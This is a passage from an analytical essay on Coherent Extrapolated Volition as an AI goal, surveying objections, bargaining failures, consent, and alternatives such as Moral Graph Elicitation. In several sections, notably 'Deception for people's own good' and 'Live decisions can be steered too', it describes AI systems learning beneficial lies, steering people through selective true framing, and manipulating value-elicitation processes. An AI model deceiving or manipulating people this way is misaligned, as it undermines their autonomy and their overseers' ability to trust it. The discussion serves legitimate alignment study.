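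CEV doesn't require unanimity, so it can do more good and more harm than a rule that does. Its defenders expect that if their AI does nothing, somebody else will build a dangerous one, so a rule that favours inaction could be as risky as one that permits some influence. Carroll and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose judgement should count, and an AI might be able to do the same.

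### Deception for people's own good

CEV contains no rule against lying, though lying might seem easier to rule out than influence in general. Kazeev and Phan explain why an AI might find lies useful in *Position*, the June 2026 paper which warned that CEV doesn't guarantee honesty. Exaggerating confidence in a treatment can get patients to stick to it, and leaving out some facts may get someone to abandon a doomed business plan. A system that learns only from results can't distinguish a good honest answer from a beneficial lie, so it will learn to lie if lying works.

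Kazeev and Phan don't claim that an idealised humanity would approve of this. Fred may well hate being fooled, and if most people feel the same way on reflection, CEV would be honest with them. But Kazeev and Phan don't want CEV's honesty to depend on whether people feel that way.

The proposed remedy is to make honesty a fixed constraint that the AI can't trade against its goal. The table of messages shows why a penalty for lying might not be enough. Suppose the AI wants Fred to ask for B and loses 5 points for lying. The lie about the scorpion scores 95 − 5 = 90, which is still higher than 85 for the truth. With a 15-point penalty, the truth scores higher, 85 to 80, but the lie would score higher again if the truth worked only 70% of the time. A constraint rules out the lie before the AI compares messages, so the AI tells Fred where the diamond is.

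Kazeev and Phan add accuracy and lawfulness as constraints, which the AI can always satisfy by refusing a request. They don't expect perfect honesty in practice, but they would hold an AI to a higher standard than the society around it. For example, it might help write a sales pitch but wouldn't invent a testimonial. They would never allow it to assert something that it internally represents as false.

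This would prevent the most obvious abuses, and it doesn't depend on the extrapolation being right. But a system can also steer people with true statements. Kazeev and Phan let the AI choose its framing, its emphasis and when to give information, as an honest doctor might. That leaves a lot of freedom to an AI that has many true things to say and can predict the effect of each. An AI that mistakenly valued Y at 5 would still have a reason to persuade the person to want Y, and might do so without saying anything false.

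Yudkowsky kept rights of this kind out of the starting procedure because he expected to get some of them wrong. He guessed that its successor would have a built-in Bill of Rights, which could include a right not to be deceived. But the AI would have no such rule while preparing the predicted outcome for the Last Judge to look at.

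## The objection that idealised wishes may be unstable, alien or unfair to some

Defenders answer the worry about steering by tying the AI to what people would have wanted on reflection before it influenced them. This works only if there is a definite answer to what they would have wanted and people today have a reason to accept it. Philosophers have doubted both conditions, even for a single person. With billions of people, there is also the problem of what happens to those whose wishes are overridden.

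### Taking advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers discussed something like volition long before it was proposed as a goal for an AI. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. In the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) trace the idea through John Rawls and later writers and ask whether the standard objections to it also apply to CEV.

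If a person's good is whatever a fully informed version of them would want, then Fred's good is box B. But someone who plans to see a film needs to look up when it starts, and their informed version wouldn't want to look it up, because it already knows. Several philosophers therefore define a person's good as what the informed version would advise the real person to do. Connie Rosati called such accounts "Ideal Advisor" theories in 1995.

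David Sobel had published four objections to them a year earlier. One is that a person has too many advisers. A fully informed Fred at thirty and a fully informed Fred at sixty may give conflicting advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining their advice means comparing how strongly Fred wants things at different ages, which may be as hard as comparing the wishes of different people.

Two more objections concern experience. Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's judgement of another. Fred might have to be a monk to know what a monk's life is worth, but then he might only be able to judge a soldier's life as a monk would. The most plausible solution Sobel found was an adviser who lives every life in turn, forgets each one before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering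 life as a monk may be very different from living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. Requiring a sane adviser may not help, because anyone similar enough to Fred to speak for him might go mad.

Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to near-perfection might see Fred's ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Fred would be better off dead.

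Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest that the AI could simulate many versions of Fred, who start at different ages and develop in different ways, and appoint some of them to a parliament whose members vote and trade. The AI could then combine conflicting advice without any version having to live more than one life. The parliament may not help with the last objection. Its members could also misjudge lives they haven't lived, and if most of Fred's possible lives would drive him mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. One commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as a final solution to conflicts between people.

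Muehlhauser and Williamson also point out that an Ideal Advisor theory has to be right in every case, because it is meant to define a person's good, while CEV only has to estimate that good well enough to produce a nice place to live. This is a reasonable defence of CEV if its errors are small. It helps less if Fred's advisers disagree because there is no single answer to estimate.

Yudkowsky, replying to Sobel's objections in the comments, doubted that the best judge of a life is someone who has lived it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather the AI judge possible experiences by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire later. He accepted that this leaves much of the problem unsolved. Having a child, for example, teaches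 people what being a parent is like and also changes what they care about. Someone designing the extrapolation would have to decide how much of that change counts as learning.

Yudkowsky traced the "better off dead" objection to the known human tendency to feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. If Fred's life rates 60 and the adviser's rates 100, the adviser may feel the difference of 40 as 80 or 100. Yudkowsky would have the extrapolated Fred rate each life on its own, without using his own as the starting point, and use an accurate model of how the real Fred would feel. Another commenter thought that an adviser who found Fred's life so poor would recommend improving it. That seems right, at least if someone can improve it, and a superintelligence probably could.

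### An adviser Fred can't understand

A reader of the Arbital page suggested giving the improved self only the knowledge and skills the real person could acquire with enough time and resources. This would keep the improved Fred fairly close to the real one. In Arbital's own version, the improved Fred would know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does. A mind like that may have reasons Fred could never follow, and he might wonder why he should care what it wants.

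Yudkowsky took this objection seriously in 2004. He could imagine handing the world to a volition nobody understands, but he wrote, "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason". He would use people's medium-distance wishes, which they could come to understand with enough education, to decide whether to trust the more distant ones. Each person would then trust a somewhat wiser version of themselves to decide whether to trust a much wiser one.

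Such a chain can end a long way from where it began, even if everyone in it approves of the next step. Suppose each new Fred keeps 99% of what the last one cared about. After a hundred steps, only about 37% of the original Fred's concerns are left (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). Dropping the other 63% is moral progress if those concerns were mistakes, but a loss to the original Fred if each Fred simply got used to being slightly different.

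Infants show how much the result can depend on what the designers take for granted. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and that this goal comes only from its genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated the infant's wishes alone might turn it into a strange kind of super-infant. Yudkowsky thinks most people would want infants to grow up human, but he accepts that a later civilisation might find nothing wrong with super-infants. Adults do have ideas about who they want to become, so "more the people we wished we were" gives the AI more to work with. But those ideas may be vague or contradictory, in which case the result depends on the designers' assumptions for adults too.

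### Hearing the arguments in a different order

Fred's conclusions might also depend on the path he took to reach them. In 2008 a reader called Marcello, commenting on Yudkowsky's essays about ethics, objected that small things, such as a person's mood on hearing an argument, could influence which arguments they trust. Once Fred trusts an argument, he will probably use it to judge the next one.

Suppose Fred hears two arguments about promises. The first is that he should keep his promises even when breaking them would do more good, because otherwise nobody could rely on him. The second is that only suffering ultimately matters, and rules are useful when they reduce it. If the first argument convinces him before he hears the second, the second may sound like an excuse for cheating. If he hears them in the opposite order, keeping promises may seem like a handy rule with many exceptions. He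 knows the same facts and has heard the same arguments in both cases. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, though most of these differences presumably won't matter.

One reply is that the improved Fred would know about this effect, since it is a fact about him. Most people wouldn't want their values to depend on such an accident, so he would keep thinking until he found values that didn't.

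This reply works well for factual questions. A juror who learns that the first witness tends to sway her can reread the testimony in another order. There is a fact about whether the accused was at the scene, and she could test her method on old cases with known answers. Fred can't test his method this way if his values have no such fact to match. He learns that his view of promises is partly an accident, but he doesn't learn which view to give up. The two Freds may even disagree about how to correct for this, because one thinks he should stand by his commitments and the other wants to average over all the orders.

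In easier cases, people may be able to settle their circular preferences once they know about them. Arbital suggests that a helper could work out what the person with circular pizza preferences would ask for after learning about the circularity. If the answer varied wildly with how the helper explained the problem, the helper could go back to offering all three toppings at once. The person can enjoy the pizza without settling their preferences, but a similarly harmless fallback is harder to find for a choice that determines the future of humanity.

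CEV's better protection is that the AI doesn't have to act on every conclusion. Suppose it models a thousand Freds hearing the arguments in different orders and moods. If 990 of them object to becoming paperclips and 520 put promises first, the AI can prevent the paperclips and leave the question of promises open. In Yudkowsky's terms, the second result has too much spread. This largely answers the charge that CEV would impose an accidental conclusion on Fred, but it also means that CEV might not help with the moral questions where he most wanted help. Somebody also has to choose which orders and moods the AI tries. Yudkowsky's 2004 limit of two orders doesn't settle this, because it applies to the steps of the extrapolation rather than to the arguments a modelled person hears.

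Some defenders aren't worried by this problem because they would be happy with any of the possible results, as long as all of them were good. Whether they are right depends on how much the results differ. Two versions of Fred who disagree about promises might each be content to live in the other's ideal world, or each might regard it as a disaster.

### Whether different people would come to agree

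Yudkowsky expects mistakes to fade and kind wishes to add up. He also thinks that most people have some wish to be better, since this wish looks the same in every culture. But he calls his evidence "worthless reasoning", because it is only intuition and history books contain few interviews with people of below-average virtue.

Better information can remove only the disagreements that ignorance causes. Many freed slaves in ancient Rome bought slaves, although they knew as well as anyone what slavery was like. Perhaps they would have changed their minds if they had been more the people they wished to be, but some of them may have wished to be rich Romans with many slaves.

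Greater power can also reveal differences that didn't matter before. Suppose Alice gives pleasure 60% of the weight and achievement 40%, and Bob does the opposite. Today they choose between 5 units of each and 3 units of each, so they both take the first. A superintelligence then offers them a world with 100 units of pleasure and no achievement, or one with 100 units of achievement and no pleasure. Alice scores these worlds at 60 and 40, and Bob scores them at 40 and 60, so they now want different worlds even though their values haven't changed.

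They may still be able to reach a deal. If the AI can also create a world with 70 units of each, both of them will score it at 70 and prefer it. The prospects for CEV therefore depend on which compromises are available as well as on how similar people are.

The AI also has to decide how much agreement is enough. If it needs 99% agreement, a 2% minority who believe that death is good for everyone could stop it from curing old age. If it needs only 60%, a majority might agree to harm a small group. The 2004 rule that made it easier to prevent things than to promote them would help the small group, but people could argue about whether curing old age counts as promoting long life or preventing death.

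### One per cent who want Hell for everyone else

If people's wishes don't converge, their extrapolated selves could bargain. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a serious flaw in one version of this, in which delegates representing everyone negotiate in a parliament based on Bostrom's.

Each delegate will compare any proposed deal with what happens if there is no deal. In the version Cederborg criticises, a randomly chosen person would then become dictator. This looks fair, since everyone has the same chance. But suppose that 1% of people want Hell for everybody except themselves. For the other 99%, call an empty universe 0, the best possible future +1 and Hell −100. If those 99% all want the same future, the random choice is worth this much to them:

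0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

For the 99%, the random choice is slightly worse than nothing, so they would prefer an empty universe. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in return for not hurting anyone, and the others will agree. If Hell were 1,000 times as bad as the best future is good, the random choice would be worth −9.01, and the 99% might accept a future far worse than extinction to avoid it.

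The 1% have this power only if they really want other people to suffer. Someone who threatened others merely to get a better deal would fail, because the AI could tell they were bluffing. It is hard to know how many people would still want Hell for others after they learned more and thought longer. The table gives the share of malicious people above which the random choice is worse than nothing for the rest.

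| How bad Hell is, compared with how good the best future is | Malicious share needed |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 0.99% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

If the ratio were a million, about 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion would be enough. But a superintelligence might be able to make people's best experiences as intense as their worst, in which case the ratio would be close to 1 and a small group would have little power. Nobody knows which is more realistic, and it would be reckless to assume the ratio will be close to 1.

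As Yudkowsky agreed in 2023, the builders shouldn't use a random dictator as the baseline. They could choose an empty universe, so the 99% would never have to accept an outcome worse than 0. But people who hate everyone else's happiness could still refuse every good deal and leave the others with nothing.

Cederborg suggests giving each person some control over wishes that concern them. The AI might count a wish about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of counting it. A wish to torture him would fail both tests. But if someone sincerely believed that pain would save Steve's soul, their wish to torture him could pass as concern unless the extrapolation corrected the belief. Other wishes could harm Steve without being about him, such as a wish to cover all the world's farmland with monuments. Even so, the rule would remove the most direct way for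 a few malicious people to threaten everyone else.

### A selfish majority, and a veto for the builders

A majority could also do terrible harm without wanting anyone to suffer. In 2004 Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people were nice. The other 80% might vote for a rule that anyone with computing power can do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule wouldn't hurt any of the six billion people voting, so the selfish ones would have no reason to oppose it. They might also exclude the nice 20% from the next round, or make sure they grew up selfish too.

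Christian Rovner, an early reader, was uncomfortable with a procedure that could produce this result. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, so a majority who don't believe in a right might prevail. He saw no way to prevent this without taking over the world himself, and offered only the Last Judge as protection. He also disliked the idea of giving more weight to wise and kind people, because it would take votes away from everyone else and a majority of extrapolated people would still have to decide who was wise.

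Arbital describes an even harder case called the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90% of extrapolated humanity want rights for themselves but also want to be allowed to create artificial people and hurt them. They enjoy this so much that they win even in a parliament that accounts for how strongly people care. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, ten people who object with a full weight of 1 would lose to ninety people who each have a weight above about 0.11.

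The people who build and pay for the AI belong to the other 10%. They have several reasons to give everyone an equal say, but these no longer seem to apply. It can't be a matter of fairness, because the result is monstrously unfair to the artificial people. The builders don't need the majority's support either, since in this example the majority did nothing to help or permit the project. And they can't see the result as the verdict of a wiser judge. Arbital suggests the following procedure:

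1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and works out what it would do to carry them out.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and these extrapolated contributors vote yes or no on the result.
3. If they vote yes, the AI goes ahead. If they vote no, it extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
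4. The extrapolated contributors vote on this fallback. The AI carries it out if they vote yes, and otherwise shuts down safely.

People might change their wishes to get them past the vote, so the AI has to extrapolate those wishes as though people weren't worried about the vote. Otherwise the contributors could influence the result before they had voted. The AI also removes any tactical reason they might have to vote no, such as expecting to do better under the fallback. They are supposed to reject a result only if it is too horrible to allow, and they can't ask for changes.

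Arbital describes the fallback as "poetic justice". If powerful people may ignore everyone else, then the contributors may ignore the parts of people that would ignore others. Someone who wanted to rule over others would have little principled basis for objecting. According to Arbital, fairness also doesn't oblige the contributors to run the machine if they would regret having built it at all.

The contributors could choose among at most three outcomes, which gives them about 1.6 bits of influence, the same as the three tries Yudkowsky allowed in 2004. That is little power compared with writing the AI's values directly. But the procedure works only if the contributors are better than the majority. If they would also enjoy owning artificial people, they will vote yes. If they are more selfish than everyone else, they might find a generous result horrible and reject it. Weighting votes by contribution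 could also let a few rich funders decide the result.

Another gap in the fallback is that someone might care deeply about all other humans but not at all about artificial minds. The AI would remove that indifference only if artificial minds counted as "others", which the builders would have to decide before the extrapolation began.

### Who gets a say

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, and Arbital would include all living humans. It gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, if animals deserve a say, people's extrapolated wishes will give them one, but if the builders include animals by mistake, the mistake may be impossible to correct. Second, an animal's extrapolated wishes could be very strange. The animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule as gods over other, suffering animals. People can care about a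 dog's welfare without wanting to live by its extrapolated opinions. Third, people who want to protect animals can use their own share of influence for that, which may seem fairer to people who don't care about animals.

Arbital admits that the first two reasons would also justify leaving out most humans. If it is right to include everybody, the contributors' extrapolated wishes will do so, and other people's wishes could also contain something horrible. The case for including all humans but not animals therefore depends mostly on the third reason and on the earlier point that animals, unlike people, can't withdraw their support. People's ability to withdraw support is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't show that animals matter less.

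The same reasoning excludes any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, who are not here to object. Some of them might have wishes as alien to us as a parasitic wasp's.

Leaving out the dead is harder to justify. Their wishes would be much less alien, and some of them helped to create the field, including the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Arbital's answer is that "people who are still alive" is a simple line that includes everyone in present politics. It adds that a large enough majority of extrapolated people could decide to add the physicist Leo Szilard later, and that he couldn't object if they didn't.

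Arbital includes young children among the people whose wishes the AI would extrapolate, as well as frozen patients if doctors could revive them, partly because they will live in the future the AI creates.

That is also true of people who don't exist yet, including the artificial people whom the selfish majority would create and hurt, but the line leaves them out. These artificial people can't object until they exist, and by then the rules that allow others to hurt them will already be in force. They would have to depend on humans alive now to care about them, and in Arbital's example 90% of those humans don't.

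## The view that people's actual decisions should prevail

Arbital's extrapolation base includes everyone alive today, but the AI consults its models of these people and doesn't have to ask them anything. Some critics think this is a mistake however accurate the models are, because predicting what people would decide is no substitute for letting them decide.

### Who has the last word about Fred

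Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contains both sides of this dispute. He says a friend must stop if Fred still disagrees, but he doesn't hold the AI to that rule. Fred's present whim counts for something in his volition, but it may be overridden if his future self would "predictably shriek in horror". The AI could then act against Fred's objections without explaining why. Yudkowsky thinks it is silly and even harmful for people to argue with their own extrapolated volition, because they may invent reasons to reject an answer they would otherwise have reached.

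His rule for friends rests on their faults as helpers, so a helper without those faults could presumably go further. An anti-paternalist would restrain the friend instead because Fred's life is his own to run, even badly. On that view, even a helper who was always right about Fred would wrong him by taking over.

The story of the genie supports CEV less than it seems to. The genie does harm by granting a dangerous wish, so a better genie would refuse, just as a friend may refuse to lend Fred a gun. Fred is still free to act without the friend's help. But CEV could change the world around him while he protested, and that needs a separate justification.

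### Consent

A patient who agrees to an operation gives the surgeon a permission she didn't have before. Even an accurate prediction that he would agree doesn't give her that permission. Doctors do act on guesses about what unconscious patients would want, but those patients can't answer, while most of the people in the extrapolation base can.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to bring their actions into line with their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. CEV is better than most impositions because it takes the goals from Fred, but he never authorises anyone to act on them.

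Christian Rovner, the reader who worried about selfish majorities, also objected that CEV could coerce individuals. He wanted a minority to have power over themselves but not over others. Yudkowsky replied that this would still mean choosing libertarianism for all of humanity. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest touch without consent, but had come to think this would destroy a good deal of human nature, including parts he valued.

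Defenders of Coherent Extrapolated Volition can reply that no policy has everyone's consent, including leaving things alone. If the AI holds back a cure until everybody agrees to it, some people will die without having agreed to wait. This is a better reply than pointing out that people already affect one another without permission, because someone who dislikes a neighbour's music can complain or move away, but nobody can move away from a change in the background rules of the universe. I think the cure example defeats the idea that each person should have a veto, though people could still demand a say in how the decision is made.

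### Accountability

Democracies override objectors too. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out in *Societal and technological progress* (2025) that people follow rules they dislike for several reasons. They may accept a judge's ruling because they think the process is valid, or obey because the state forces them to, as when the American federal government enforced desegregation. But people who lose in court know who decided, and can usually read the reasons and appeal.

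Under CEV, Fred would struggle to hold anyone responsible. Yudkowsky tells readers to assign moral responsibility for the whole repair to the Singularity Institute and its donors. But the programmers would have no special role after the launch, so they couldn't change anything if Fred blamed them.

Defenders can reply that the system looks for its own mistakes, and that people would live under a few easily learned rules. But Fred could know the rules without knowing the reasons for them, which would make it hard for him to point out an error in the reasoning. He would have to rely on the AI to find its own errors, and accountability exists largely because people don't trust the powerful to find theirs.

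### Reaching a conclusion oneself

People don't mind being told where a diamond is, but for some questions they value the answer partly because they worked it out themselves. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that Fred will forgive his brother after ten years of thinking about it, and arranges their lives today as if he already had. Fred would get the outcome without having forgiven his brother.

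Yudkowsky agrees with much of this, which is why he wants the AI to keep quiet. He writes that he needs to make his own decisions so that he can someday "grow up and vote". He would also like to know that his personal choices had played a part in the extrapolation, which would give him a sense of participation, but he guesses that CEV could work without it.

His defenders can add that if people care about deciding for themselves, their extrapolated wishes will include that, and the AI will let them decide. This reply can answer almost any objection of this kind, but it makes people's right to decide depend on a forecast. If the AI concluded that wiser people wouldn't care about deciding, actual people would lose the right. Someone who thinks this unacceptable has to protect the right whatever the extrapolation predicts, as *Position* does with honesty.

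### Asking people which values are wiser

Critics of CEV also need some way to combine people's decisions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed one called Moral Graph Elicitation. It works as follows:

1. A participant chooses a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. One of the three in the study came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.
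2. A chatbot interviews the participant about what they would pay attention to in answering. If they begin with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices they have made themselves, or about somebody they admire.
3. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", a short description with a list of things to attend to. The participant can edit the card until it seems right.
4. The language model GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants judge whether the person became wiser.
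5. If a majority agree, the two values get an arrow between them, pointing to the wiser one. The resulting network is the moral graph.

Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns.

PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, then ranks the values. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, A wiser than C, and D wiser than A. A has two arrows pointing to it and D has one, so a simple count puts A first. In a simplified version of PageRank, each value starts with one point and passes its total along its arrow. A reaches a total of 3 points and passes them to D, so D finishes with 4 and ranks first.

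Klingefjord and colleagues tried this on 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and politics. Half finished within about 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly, even though most values didn't win.

The ranking may also give more weight to experience. In the 60 conversations where participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. That is encouraging, but it is one value on one question, and it came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

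Participants endorsed values from their own question 38.2% of the time and values from other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values carry over to new situations. It might also mean that people approve of attractive values whatever the situation, which would raise doubts about a method that ties each value to a context.

The researchers prefer an explicit target to CEV, which they think treats people as "black boxes". The phrase is slightly unfair because CEV would model minds in great detail, but people couldn't inspect the result. Anyone can read a moral graph, trace a value back to the participants who expressed it, and look for signs of tampering. The researchers also expect values that people have used in their own choices to be harder to fake than slogans. They tested this only on participants who weren't trying to cheat, and those who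 started with slogans felt as well represented as the rest.

### Deliberating about the will of humanity

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want powerful systems to follow the "will of humanity". They define a person's will as the judgments that person reaches after deliberation and is prepared to act on. They imagine a table with a row for every living person and a column for every statement about the future, where each cell records how well the statement fits the person's will. A system calculates how well a possible future suits a person by multiplying each cell in that person's row by how far the future fulfils the statement, then adding up the results.

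For example, suppose Fred's cells are 0.9 for "nobody goes hungry" and 0.2 for "trains run all night". A future that fully achieves the first and half achieves the second scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Konya and colleagues don't settle how to combine Fred's score with everyone else's, and much of the trouble with CEV began with that problem.

A system may fill in the cells only from voluntary actions whose effects people understand, such as votes. Taiwan used a platform called Polis in this way to help make policy on ride-sharing, and United Nations peacemakers used one called Remesh in Libya. Participants propose statements, respond to each other's statements and often change their minds, while mediators draw attention to particular views and keep the discussion civil. The system then lists possible actions, predicts their effects, compares these effects with what people have expressed,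 and acts.

The table is far too large to fill. Konya and colleagues calculate that if everyone on earth contributed one statement and then spent a whole year responding to statements, at ten seconds each, they would fill 0.04% of it. A powerful AI might also take millions of actions a minute. The AI would have to guess most of the cells, so this approach also needs forecasts, though mainly of what people would say today.

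It also moves towards CEV when it deals with mistakes. Konya and colleagues would count Fred's wish for box A as the misinformed part of his will. They suggest giving priority to the well-informed part, which is what he would still want if he understood reality perfectly. Finding that part requires working out what Fred would want if he knew more. The difference from CEV is that Fred could be told the facts and asked again, at least when the facts are simple.

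### Living together without a common goal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think it is a mistake to search for a shared will. They reject the idea that society is a group with a hidden common goal whose members disagree only because they misunderstand something, and they regard CEV as perhaps the purest version of that idea. They argue that societies contain disagreements that no argument will remove, and hold together because people have courts, legislatures and a shared sense of what behaviour is appropriate.

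The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people get a whole, detailed morality from their own culture. They feel as strongly about the parts that only their culture accepts as about the parts that everyone accepts, and they can't easily tell which are which. An AI that acted only on what all cultures shared might therefore leave out much of what each person cares about most.

In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They also cite evidence that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think.

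This objection is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who never assumed that people would agree on everything. Leibo and colleagues also read his story about al-Qaeda programmers as showing enemies who discover that they share a single volition, but the enemies agree only on a method. The objection still holds where idealised people do agree, because CEV ranks their agreement above the disagreements of real people, who may see this as someone else's values imposed on them.

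As an alternative, Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to have more information about the situations they work in and to keep adjusting to people's approval and disapproval. Communities would shape the systems they use, and many overlapping authorities would share control. This approach suits a world with many AI systems, where a comedy writer's assistant can follow different norms from a technical support assistant. It offers less guidance on what a single dominant superintelligence should do, because Leibo and colleagues mainly advise preventing anyone from becoming that powerful.

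Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They don't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, because a good life varies with culture, circumstances and a person's stage of development. They model the AI's role on that of a good lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to them. Such an AI would tell Fred where the diamond is and then give him whichever box he asked for.

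However, Fred can't individually dismiss an AI that sets the rules for everyone, the way a client can dismiss a lawyer. Even in private matters, respecting people's decisions may not settle what to do. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, so when she makes such a request, her two decisions conflict and the assistant has to override one of them.

### Live decisions can be steered too

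Each of these methods puts something between people and their decision, such as an interviewer, a mediator or a story. A system that could predict people's responses could steer their decision by choosing which version to use.

In Moral Graph Elicitation, GPT-4 writes each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so asking participants whether it was one is close to asking a leading question. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. PageRank could magnify the effect. In the earlier example, if someone got a majority to accept a single story leading from D to a new value, E, then E would receive all of D's points and rank first with 5.

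A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes their survey results look less reassuring. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to distinguish the values people already held from suggestions they merely accepted. Users may be satisfied because the AI listened well or because it subtly manipulated them. The warning is about methods that record values as free text, and the researchers think structured cards help. But a chatbot writes the cards too, so the fact that 89.1% felt well represented doesn't show whether the cards record their own values or the chatbot's suggestions.

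Leibo and colleagues respond to the worry about manipulation by calling for decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when someone attacks it. They say more about this goal than about how to achieve it. Separate authorities would be harder to capture all at once, but this advantage would shrink if they all relied on the same AI model for advice.

One clear advantage of live methods is that people can experiment on them, which nobody can do with the improved people in CEV. Researchers could write every story in both directions and count how many participants accept both, or have two mediators run the same discussion and compare the results.

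### Deciding in ignorance

Letting people's decisions prevail means letting their mistakes prevail too. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that norms of helpfulness at work still leave women with more than their share of unrewarding tasks. If the ancient Greeks had deliberated carefully about glorious death, they might have produced a better account of it without questioning whether to aim for it, especially if no slaves or women took part.

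A process can also hide disagreements that might have led people to change their minds. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible, and that the conditions of a deliberation matter as much as its outcome. Moral Graph Elicitation leaves out the conflicts it can't resolve, about 4% of cases. That gives an AI some discretion, but a reader of the graph could assume nobody had raised those questions.

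Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that their method can find only wisdom that some human already has, and may do badly in situations unlike any that people have faced. A superintelligence would probably create many such situations. They hope the superintelligence could propose new values and arrows, which people would check one at a time. This would be a kind of extrapolation in which living people could see each step and agree to it. But the AI would also write the arguments for each step, and the better it became at persuading people, the less their agreement would show that the step was good.

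## How well AI systems now predict what people choose

An AI that extrapolates people's wishes, or persuades them to accept new ones, has to predict how they will respond to things they haven't seen. Researchers have tested how well current systems predict people's choices in laboratory games, surveys and medical decisions. The systems often score high, but people's choices are also fairly easy to guess. A score means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a simple guess and with how consistently people answer when asked the same question twice.

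### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur to predict choices in any experiment that someone can describe in words, and reported it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In one common type of experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. Given the record so far, Centaur outputs a probability for each possible next choice.

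Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. On average, it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made (this is the geometric mean, equivalent to an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44). The figure was about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people well in a new version of a familiar task, which replaced spaceships with magic carpets.

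Critics suspected that Centaur was relying on patterns in people's earlier answers. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it did best and deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to press the J key every time. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the list of keys each person had pressed, it still did better on two. To that extent, Centaur predicts people's choices from their earlier ones, like the program that predicts Fred will pick the left-hand box because he usually does.

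But habit is only part of the explanation. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. They then hid what participants saw and what results they got, but left in their past choices. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so the models must have been using the content of the experiments.

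Oh and Gobet also found that model size barely matters for familiar experiments. With suitable training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters can match one with 70 billion, and all the models score within a narrow band, "as though against a ceiling". The rest of people's behaviour may be random, or this kind of training may be unable to capture it. On eighteen experiments outside the training data, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen models with the extra training beat the best model without it. This result matters more for CEV, because nobody has training data from improved people.

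Training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at predicting what people choose. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested many models on a collection of experiments 3.5 times larger than Centaur's, and found that this training consistently made them match human behaviour less closely.

### Individuals and their digital twins

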